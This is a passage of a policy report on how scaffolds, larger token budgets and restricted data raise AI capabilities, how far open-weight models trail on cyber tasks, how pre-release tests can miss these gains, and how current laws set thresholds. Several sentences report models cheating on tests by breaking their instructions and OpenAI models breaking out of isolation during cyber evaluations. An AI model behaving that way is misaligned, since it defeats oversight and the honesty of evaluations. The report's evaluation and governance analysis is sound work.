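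| Test | One attempt | Most common of 160 answers | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.9% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6% | Not applicable | 56.7% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

On AIME, a vote among 160 answers accounts for 24 of the 29 points gained, so most of the gain comes from repeated attempts. Combining solutions matters more on HMMT, where voting accounts for only 8 of the 20 points gained. Each of these tests has just 30 problems. The gain is smallest on SuperGPQA, which fits the idea that extra reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned.

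The base model also limits what the scaffold can do. Over the rounds, accuracy rose towards the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 16, and Venkatraman and colleagues treat that share as an upper bound.

The comparison with o3-mini favors the Qwen model because o3-mini ran without the scaffold. The Qwen model is also about half a year newer, so better training probably explains part of its success. Stronger models benefit from the scaffold too. Gemini 3 Flash's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 37.8% to 59.3%, beating Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost.

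#### DeepSeek's extra tokens

The other example is DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that Goemans and colleagues say beat the "generally superior" Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a separate experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, achieved those results. The ordinary version scored lower than Gemini on all eight tests in the comparison.

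DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data and penalised long answers less than usual. It also added training data and a reward method for mathematical proofs. A user of the ordinary model couldn't have got the same result just by allowing more tokens. Under the 2026 definition, reinforcement learning for reasoning counts as part of the base model, so this example mixes a training gain with an inference gain.

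Speciale's wins over Gemini were also narrow and limited to mathematics. It beat Gemini on four mathematics tests by 1.0 to 1.7 points. On a test of graduate-level science, it used twice as many tokens as Gemini and scored 85.7% to Gemini's 91.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it used 2.3 times as many and scored 7 points lower. DeepSeek acknowledges that Speciale uses tokens much less efficiently than Gemini.

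Both examples show that extra computation can make up for some missing training, and the data on trading training compute for run-time compute suggest the same. Neither example shows a weaker model catching up with a stronger one when both have the same help.

### How far open-weight models trail

The gap matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them once people have downloaded the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the lead of closed models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

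AISI estimated this lead at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

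A newer test suggests that the gap has stayed about the same while both sides have improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models reach similar levels on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Neither model completed the hardest network.

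Estimates from other groups vary more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Epoch AI and Raschka, 2026) uses general indexes that combine many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index for cyber ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers one of these tests.

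| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days when the weights came out |
| Epoch AI | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
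| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The size of the gap depends on the test and on the date of the comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on AISI's short tasks and by about eight months on CAISI's overall measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

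It isn't clear that the gap is shrinking in general. On Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that the gap seemed to be widening on complex tasks. AISI's finding that the gap had narrowed covers only cyber ability. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released, so their real lead could be longer.

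### Why similar scores can hide different abilities

A weaker model can match a stronger one on one test and still do worse at related work. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from late 2025, scored 94.5% on AIME 2025 in DeepSeek's comparison, against 94.6% for GPT-5. But CAISI found it only a modest improvement on the older DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematical reasoning, and still behind the leading American models. Competition mathematics has short answers that a program can check, which makes it convenient to train on.

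Long tasks expose differences between models that short ones can miss. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan, both of which a multi-step attack needs.

An average can also hide the most important failures and successes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks that give credit for partial progress towards exploiting a known flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, yet it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation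 has no active defenders, so finishing it doesn't show that the model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

Models can also reach the same answer in different ways. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on tests by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 got correct answers by breaking its instructions. Such answers don't demonstrate the skill the test was meant to measure. This is a reason to distrust equal scores, but not to assume that open-weight models are always worse than they look, because closed models cheat too.

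Price has the opposite effect. At the developers' list prices, AISI calculates that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek V4 Pro runs. Repeated runs help if the model fails through bad luck, but not if it lacks an essential skill. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber tasks even when it was released.

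Some tasks don't require frontier capabilities. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3, with about $1,000 of computing power, could exploit flaws in six recent versions of Firefox before users received the fixes. The model was months behind the leading models but already good enough for an attack that could affect ordinary users. This is an example of the rising floor argument, although the result doesn't show how much of the ability came from the model and how much from the system around it.

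### Small teams

Building a scaffold costs far less than training a frontier model, and many scaffolds need no training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. At the rates in their survey, fine-tuning a model of that size to use several tools would take about 0.1% of the original compute, or $50,000. Fine-tuning it to use a web browser would take about 0.01%, or $5,000.

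Testing a scaffold still costs money. Suppose a team tries 20 versions and runs each one ten times. At $85 per run, AISI's figure for a very long run, that comes to $17,000. Another 500 hours of skilled work at METR's rate of $150 an hour would add $75,000. The total of $92,000 is less than a five-hundredth of the GPT-4 estimate. These figures are only an illustration, but they suggest that a small company could afford the work and that skilled labour might cost more than the computing power.

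Big Sleep shows that a scaffold can help a model find real security flaws, but Google built it, so it isn't evidence about small teams. Goemans and colleagues also cite several systems that model developers didn't build. The security company DarkNavy built one in which several agents work together to find flaws, and a research group built Vul-RAG, which looks up relevant knowledge before judging whether code is vulnerable. Goemans and colleagues describe such builders as having few resources, but give no budgets or team sizes. Poetiq's result on ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence that an outside firm can beat the developer's own set-up, because ARC Prize checked the score and the cost.

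Well-resourced attackers build scaffolds too, as in the state-sponsored misuse of Claude Code in 2025.

#### Copying a scaffold

A team can use a scaffold that somebody else invented. A scaffold consists of code and prompts, so once it has been published or leaked, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. A programmer may be able to rebuild one from a description alone. Goemans and colleagues contrast scaffolds, which are easy to copy, with proprietary models, which developers can keep on their own servers. Leaked weights would spread too, but a large model still needs expensive hardware to run.

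A published scaffold gives other teams a good starting point, but they may not reproduce the announced score. A scaffold can help one model and hold back another, as the comparisons on GAIA and software repair showed. Teams may also lack the budget for thousands of model calls, or a private tool that the original depends on.

The developer of a closed model can also cut off a small team's access, which isn't possible with open weights. A team that wants to do something the developer forbids therefore has a strong reason to use an open-weight model, even a weaker one.

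### Large developers

Large developers can use every method available to outsiders and apply it to better models. A scaffold narrows the gap only if it adds more to the weaker model than to the stronger one. Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough, and that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that newer models usually gain more from large token budgets.

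But a strong model that already solves nearly every task in a test has little left to gain, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on spreadsheets and apps. Weaker models may then catch up on those tasks while the strongest models pull ahead on harder ones.

Developers can also train a model to make better use of a scaffold. Venkatraman and colleagues trained their Qwen model with ordinary reinforcement learning, then tested it with recursive self-aggregation on five sets of tasks. It did worse than before the training on four of them. They think this was because the model had practised solving problems but not combining solutions. When they also trained it to combine solutions, it beat the original model on four of the five sets, including programming, even though the training contained no programming problems.

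That experiment used a small open-weight model, and outsiders with enough skill could repeat it. They can change a closed model's weights only through the fine-tuning that its developer offers. Big developers can adjust the model and the scaffold to each other. When Tang and colleagues did this on a small scale, it nearly doubled the gain from the scaffold.

Large developers therefore probably gain the most in absolute terms. But users of weaker models may gain more in practice if extra tokens or a copied scaffold raise the model's performance past the level a particular task requires.

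### Holders of restricted assets

An asset gain is possible because reasoning can't replace missing information or equipment. Suppose a geological survey has thousands of unpublished drilling records. A language model may have learned how groundwater behaves in general, but it can't deduce what the drillers found at a particular site. With the records, it might estimate where a new well would reach water. The survey could put the relevant records in the prompt, let the model search the archive, or tune the model on the records. Equipment can also help by letting the model run a measurement that nobody has made before.

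If $f$ is the score of a model $m$ in scaffold $h$ with budget $b$, the gain from asset $a$ is

$$\Delta_a = f(m,h,b,a) - f(m,h,b,\varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ means no restricted asset. Outsiders can often measure the second term but not the first, because they don't have the asset. They may not even know which tasks to test, since a description of the task could reveal what the holder knows. The holder can measure both terms, but often has good reasons not to publish the result.

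A public data set is a poor substitute in such a test because the developer may already have trained the model on it, and adding it again would help less than adding something new. Even a published result would apply only to the asset and task tested. A result for one agency's satellite images, for example, would not show how much another agency's chemical measurements would help. Goemans and colleagues accept that, for this reason, results from government partnerships would be hard to generalise.

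They expect governments to combine their exclusive assets with AI models more often, and cite a growing number of agreements between developers and defence organisations, including Anthropic's work with the US Department of Defense and OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, a defence company. These agreements show that organisations with such assets are getting access to the models, but not how much the models improve.

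#### The factor of 1,000

Goemans and colleagues' comparison with a thousandfold increase in training compute rests on the survey by Davidson and colleagues, whose summary table gives these compute-equivalent gains for PaLM:

| Enhancement | Science and technology tests | Mathematics tests | Running cost, as multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5 | More than 67 | 1 |
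| The same, with the most common of many answers | More than 6 | More than 2,000 | More than 16 for science, more than 64 for mathematics |

The figure above 1,000 appears only when the system also votes among many answers, so it combines the gain from better data with a gain from inference. The survey's estimate for the data alone is 1,700 on one hard mathematics benchmark, but it comes from the same unreliable straight-line fit as the figure of 1,200,000 with voting.

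The results suggest that good specialised data can make a large difference, especially in mathematics, where the gain was far greater than in science. But none of this data was restricted, so we can't infer from the results whether classified measurements would produce a gain of 1.1, 10 or 1,000.

#### The closest direct evidence

Biology is a better comparison, because developers sometimes leave hazardous data out of a model's training. If the data stay restricted, only their holders can add them later. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models reduced the unwanted abilities without much damage to others, but that the protection did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. This fits the idea that someone with the missing data could restore some of the ability, but it doesn't show how much a secret data set would add.

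Restricting access to a specialised tool may also become less effective as general models improve. AISI has tested whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If an agent can rebuild a tool, its users don't need access to the original, although the data behind it may still be hard to get.

In OpenAI's protein-design tests in November 2026, general-purpose GPT-6 models designed new proteins, and specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory. The tests show that the two kinds of model can work together, but the result for the whole system doesn't show how much each contributed. It also isn't clear that any of this was an asset gain, since OpenAI ran the tests itself and so had access to the specialised models.

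## Whether tests before release can anticipate the gains

A test before release can show that a model has an ability, but it can't prove that it lacks one. If an agent fails to break into a practice network, the testers know only that it failed with their scaffold, budget and time limit. Careful evaluators therefore treat their scores as lower bounds. Starace notes that METR treats its time horizons this way, after spending two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest.

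Far more people will also work with the model after release than before it. Suppose 500 outside teams use it in the first year, and each has a 1% chance of finding a scaffold that brings out a certain ability. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one team succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99$$

The numbers are invented, and real teams tend to try similar ideas, which lowers the figure. But one success is enough if the team publishes its scaffold. Some outsiders will also have restricted assets that no tester has seen.

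A developer can give testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, or let them fine-tune it, so a careful test may find more than an ordinary customer could. A score can also be too high because the model memorised the answers or cheated, in which case the score isn't a lower bound on what the model can do.

### How large the gap can be

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested on the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified in a deliberately simple scaffold, with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Each attempt could use at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% in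 the best scaffold known to use it on the public leaderboard.

The 29 points combine several kinds of gain. The best scaffolds usually let the model use more computation, and many have prompts written for this benchmark, such as separate instructions for isolating the bug and writing tests. Some of that help wouldn't carry over to other work.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026. They used a straight line to predict models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, from their release dates. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from those ratings. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts were 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts were 55% and 66%, respectively. They think the gap on Cybench is smaller because people had put much less effort into raising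 scores there. A small gap can therefore mean that few people have tried to raise scores, which is likely for many dangerous abilities.

An earlier experiment found a smaller gain. METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised the score from 5% for the pre-trained model to about 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This brought the score to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Only the increase from METR's additions is a non-model gain under the 2026 definition.

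METR's 8 points and the 29 points on SWE-bench Verified aren't directly comparable. METR was one team with a limited set of techniques, and it kept its test tasks out of agent development, so it couldn't tune its scaffold to them. The leaderboard figure is the best result from many teams that all knew the benchmark. METR expected substantial room for further improvement.

#### The audit of published evaluations

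In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked for a related gap in the academic literature. They used a language model to analyse the abstracts of 18,574 papers that test AI in medicine, law, programming, education or science, and the full texts of 4,766 of them. They compared the model tested in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test.

The median paper's model was 10.85 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on a scale that sets GPT-5 at 150. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, so the median gap is about 1.4 times the difference between them.

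The result mostly reflects researchers' use of older or cheaper models, which isn't a problem for a developer testing its own newest one. It doesn't show how much better the tested models could have done. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Only 18.4% of the full texts give the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume the rest, and assuming too late a date overstates the gap.

Their findings on missing details are more relevant to elicitation. Among the full texts about models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% say whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small handicaps can add up. If a test has nine weak settings and each preserves 90% of the model's performance, the share left is

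$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

This assumes that the settings act independently, which they admit is a simplification, since longer reasoning can partly make up for a missing scaffold. They give the highest published score on SWE-bench Verified as 80.8%, with Claude Opus 4.6, somewhat below the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast for the start of 2026.

### Repairing avoidable failures

One remedy is to estimate what a model could do with moderate extra effort, without actually making all of that effort. In guidelines from March 2024, METR proposes that evaluators first improve their scaffold on a set of practice tasks and sort the remaining failures into three groups:

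- A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that works almost everywhere. For example, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its tokens left.
- A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- A "tradeoff" has an easy fix for one task that may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step and runs out of tokens needs to check less, but on another task the checking may be essential.

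The evaluators then run the test tasks, which they haven't used for tuning. If a failure is spurious, they repair it and continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures if the evaluators have already tried to fix that kind of failure on the practice tasks. Finally, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR suggests that another team later try to disprove this claim.

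Evaluators have to decide whether a failure is fixable before anyone has found the fix. METR's examples of real failures include trouble fitting all the necessary information from a long task into the model's context. OpenAI's two changes to the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold dealt with much the same problem and nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Before those changes, an evaluator might reasonably have called that failure real.

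METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation with this method and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The guidelines are still useful because they keep evaluators from reporting a refusal or a software bug as a lack of ability.

### Acting before the dangerous level

A developer can also allow for later gains by adding a safety buffer, which METR calls a safety margin. If $\hat{s}$ is the measured score, $T$ the dangerous level and $b$ the buffer, the developer introduces stronger protection when

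$$\hat{s} + b \ge T$$

METR intended the margin to cover improvements the developer makes before the next test and improvements outsiders make, particularly if they steal the weights. The margin works if it is at least as large as the gain that follows.

Choosing the size of a safety buffer is hard. Suppose the dangerous level is 60% on some benchmark. A buffer of 8 points, the gain in METR's experiment, triggers protection at 52%. A model that scores 33% in the test and 62% in a better scaffold would not trigger protection. A buffer of 29 points would catch it, but would also trigger protection for every other model that scores 31% or more, including those that never come near 60%. Strong protection costs money and makes a model less useful, so developers have a reason to prefer the smaller buffer.

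Another version of the buffer uses easier abilities as a warning. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes this as the standard process in developers' safety plans at the time. Developers would work out which abilities would appear before the dangerous one, test for those, and stop development or deployment if the model showed them. The paper objects that this assumes a long enough gap, in both time and computing power, between the easier abilities and the dangerous one.

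That gap can be short. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy network, while both GPT-6 models solved it in every completed run. A buffer based only on complete solutions would have given no warning of this jump. Earlier models may have made partial progress that would have served as a warning, so the jump doesn't prove that buffers fail.

### Testing at several budgets

A developer can directly measure part of the curve relating inference compute to performance. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute has stopped helping a model solve harder tasks. Above such a budget, a failure would be reasonable evidence that more tokens won't help, at least in that scaffold.

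According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster releases leave less time to run them. AISI's program optstop addresses this by ending repeat runs of a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%.

That saving comes from running fewer repeats, so it doesn't shorten a single very long run. The saving may also be smaller for the most worrying abilities. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts at a serious attack is still dangerous, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

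#### Brown's argument

Noam Brown of OpenAI considers current tests inadequate. In the 2026 lecture slides, Brown writes that safety evaluations typically use budgets below $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference, at least 100,000 times as much. In the abstract for *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the ICML conference, Brown calls for performance curves instead of single scores. Brown also wants preparedness frameworks, which are developers' rules for testing and handling dangerous abilities, to account for realistic heavy use.

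Brown wants safety evaluations to project performance to larger budgets, because nobody will spend $10 million on every test. But a projection over five tenfold increases depends almost entirely on the slope. McFadyen and colleagues measured an average gain per tenfold increase of 11.7 points on expert mathematics and 0.1 points on medical conversations. Extending those rates gives gains of 58 points and 0.5 points. The first would push many models' scores above 100%, so the gains must slow at some point, and a cheap test may not show where.

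Testers also can't reliably infer a new model's gain per token from older models, because Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in that gain over time. Tillman thinks that testing for dangerous abilities becomes much harder when models keep improving beyond the compute they used in training.

Some results can't be extrapolated from small token budgets. No model completed AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so tests at 1, 5 and 20 million would all have failed, and a curve fitted to them would predict failure at larger budgets too. Counting completed steps gives an earlier signal, but the evaluator then has to guess which step will stop the agent. AISI lists predicting large-budget results from smaller runs as an open question.

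Brown points out that agents that work for months pose a further problem, because the only sure way to find out what one can do after a month is to run it for a month. That could delay a release considerably.

One benefit of very expensive tests is that they give an early view of abilities that will later be cheap to elicit. Brown suggests that an ability that costs $1 million to elicit today might cost $100 next year. That 10,000-fold drop is much steeper than Ruiloba Portilla's median rate, a 73-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given benchmark score. At the median rate, $1 million would become about $14,000 after one year and less than $200 after two. Even so, a few expensive tests could give defenders useful time to prepare.

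### Forecasting future enhancements

Gains from better scaffolds and tools are harder to project than gains from larger budgets, because the evaluator has to allow for techniques that don't exist yet. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly such techniques improve a fixed model, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They wanted the estimate for risk assessments of open-weight and stolen models, which outsiders can keep improving for years.

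They used the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which expresses an enhancement as a multiple of training compute, and proceeded in five steps:

1. They collected gains for 19 techniques, mostly from the survey by Davidson and colleagues.
2. They adjusted many of the gains to suit an imagined "average task". WebGPT's web browser, for example, had a gain of about 20 on question answering. They judged that this counted for two-fifths of an average task, and entered 8.
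3. Within each of five categories, they discounted techniques that overlap. Toolformer had a gain of 7, but they raised it to the power of 0.3 because earlier tools did similar work. This took the total for tools from 9 to 16.
4. They combined the categories, from the largest total $C_0$ to the smallest $C_4$, giving each one less weight than the last.
5. They plotted the combined gain against the dates of the techniques and fitted a line.

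The formula in the fourth step is

$$\text{total CEG} = C_0 \cdot C_1^{M} \cdot C_2^{M^2} \cdot C_3^{M^3} \cdot C_4^{M^4}$$

with $M = 0.6$, a value that Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary. The fitted line rises by about one order of magnitude a year. On that estimate, a model two years after release would perform as if its developer had used 100 times more training compute.

The combined gain depends heavily on the choice of $M$. The final totals in the paper's table are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which combine to about 45,000. With $M$ at 0.4 the result would be about 3,200, and with $M$ at 0.8 it would be 2.4 million. The table also seems to contain an error. The total for data enhancements rises from 30 to 134 at a technique rated as adding nothing to the earlier ones. Without that jump, the combined gain would be about 19,000.

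Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this guesswork. They published the work as background for planned experiments and mainly concluded that the existing data are insufficient. They particularly wanted tests of how enhancements combine, and direct measurements of dangerous abilities instead of performance on an average task. Their total also includes instruction tuning, which now counts as part of the base model, so the yearly factor of ten probably overstates non-model gains even if the rest of the estimate is right.

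Goemans and colleagues consider it difficult, for now, to rest safety decisions on forecasts.

### Testing again after release

A developer that can't predict new techniques can retest its models after those techniques appear. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, GitHub, research papers and social media, and reassess their released models when someone finds a better method. Poetiq's scaffold for Gemini 3 Pro would have been an obvious reason to retest that model. Developers could also share information about how attackers use their models.

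This means observing gains instead of forecasting them, but the observation may come too late, especially for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot withdraw after release. Public channels also reveal only what people choose to publish, and a criminal group with an effective scaffold has a strong reason to keep it secret.

A developer can learn from a second test only if it knows exactly what the first one measured. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, propose a standard record of which model ran in which scaffold. They divide the scaffold into eight parts, including its memory, tools, permissions and checks on finished work. The record would also cover changes during a run, because some agents can now edit their own tools and settings.

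The evidence given for the proposal is that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on SWE-Bench Mobile in one scaffold and 12% in another. The test had only 50 tasks, so the difference is between solving one task and solving six. Keeping a record would be useful even without this example, because a developer that sees a higher score six months later otherwise can't tell whether outsiders have found a better method or the new test had different settings.

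### Testing for a particular actor

Goemans and colleagues propose testing what an actor with given resources could elicit from a model in a given time. Testers can meet this standard, whereas they could search for the model's absolute ceiling indefinitely. A developer might give one team $100 and a weekend to estimate what a hobbyist could elicit, and another team $50,000 and three months to estimate what a criminal group could.

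The approach becomes impractical when developers try to imitate the most capable actors. To imitate Brown's state, which has $10 million to spend, a developer would have to spend a comparable amount on each dangerous ability, and it still wouldn't have the state's classified data. The results also go out of date, because prices fall and published scaffolds save later users most of the work. A finding that a hobbyist can't do something therefore needs a date. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer who meets this standard may still not foresee everything that others will elicit.

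They mostly work at Google DeepMind, so they could closely observe at least one company's practice. In June 2026 they wrote that developers were increasingly asking this question. They also reported that frontier developers typically try to anticipate non-model gains during elicitation, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were investing in forecasting.

A model's set-up affects its behaviour as well as its ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests, which ran without the safeguards of its products. OpenAI then developed a new evaluation of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI found this tendency can be more than 100 times weaker in the production scaffold, with its usual instructions, than in the research set-up. A company that tested only the product could therefore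 miss how the same model behaves in other set-ups.

By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the change followed a finding that OpenAI's Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a compute overhead of about 20%. Monitoring can catch dangerous use that no test predicted, provided the model runs on the developer's own systems.

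### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer regards a score of 60 on a set of cyber tasks as dangerous. Before release, the developer has only its own scaffold. Six months later, an outside team publishes a better one, with the model's weights unchanged.

| Invented scores | $50 per attempt | $5,000 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's scaffold | 34 | 44 |
| Scaffold published six months after release | 46 | **66** |

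Only one of the four combinations crosses the threshold, and the developer can't test that one before release. If the developer tests only at $50, the score is 34, and it would need a buffer of at least 26 points to trigger stronger protection. If it also tests at $5,000, the score is 44, and a buffer of 16 points is enough. That score is still below the threshold, but a practical buffer is more likely to cover the smaller gap.

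A forecast could still go wrong if it adds gains that were measured separately. Suppose a system scores 34, a larger budget alone adds 10 points, and a new scaffold alone adds 12. Adding the gains predicts a score of 56, but the system scores 66 with both changes, because the new scaffold makes better use of the larger budget, which now adds 20 points instead of 10.

A developer that tests again after six months finds the problem only if it pays for the $5,000 budget. At $50, the new scaffold scores 46, and the developer might conclude that little has changed.

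The answer also depends on how much the user can spend. Someone who can spend $50 per attempt stays below the threshold with either scaffold, while a group that can spend $5,000 crosses it as soon as the new scaffold is public. If the cost of running the model falls tenfold a year, the $5,000 attempt will cost $50 two years later, and the first user can then cross the threshold too.

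## What rules should apply to: models, systems, companies or computing services

The outside team in that example made a model more dangerous without training it. The main laws on advanced models in the European Union, California and New York would probably impose no duties on that team, because they mostly use training compute to decide which companies they cover. Goemans and colleagues want to keep such rules and add others for AI systems, companies, agents and cloud providers.

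### How current laws use training compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train and can produce language, images or video. If it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that it also poses "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced models. The provider, which is the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

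According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* set the threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations. Developers above that threshold must report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

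| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the strictest model rules | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
| Extra duties above $500 million revenue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

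Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for models by inspecting models, restricting access to them and imposing fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register and that the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

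#### Scaffolds, longer runs and monitoring after release

Both state laws count the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Neither mentions the computing power used to run the finished model, so users can't push a model over the threshold by letting it reason for longer.

Scaffolds still matter for a developer that the law already covers. California's law counts making a model available for "combination with other software" as deployment, so a developer assessing deployment risks has reason to consider what others will build. But the law excludes harm from such a combination if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If a scaffold enables a harmless-looking model to carry out effective attacks, lawyers could argue at length about how much each contributed. New York's law also lets a large developer argue that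 somebody else was responsible.

Developers in both states must publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a model. Large developers must also describe how they decide which modifications are substantial. They could count a much better scaffold or a much larger token budget, but the laws don't require them to.

In the EU, the European Commission requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools", including adversarial tests. A serious test would presumably need a good scaffold and a realistic token budget. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which Goemans and colleagues note requires monitoring after release. This monitoring requirement is the most useful provision for gains that appear later because it gives providers a reason to look for them, but it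 does not apply to outside teams that produce those gains.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that changes somebody else's model can become its provider under the EU guidelines. The test compares the compute used for the change with the compute used to train the original:

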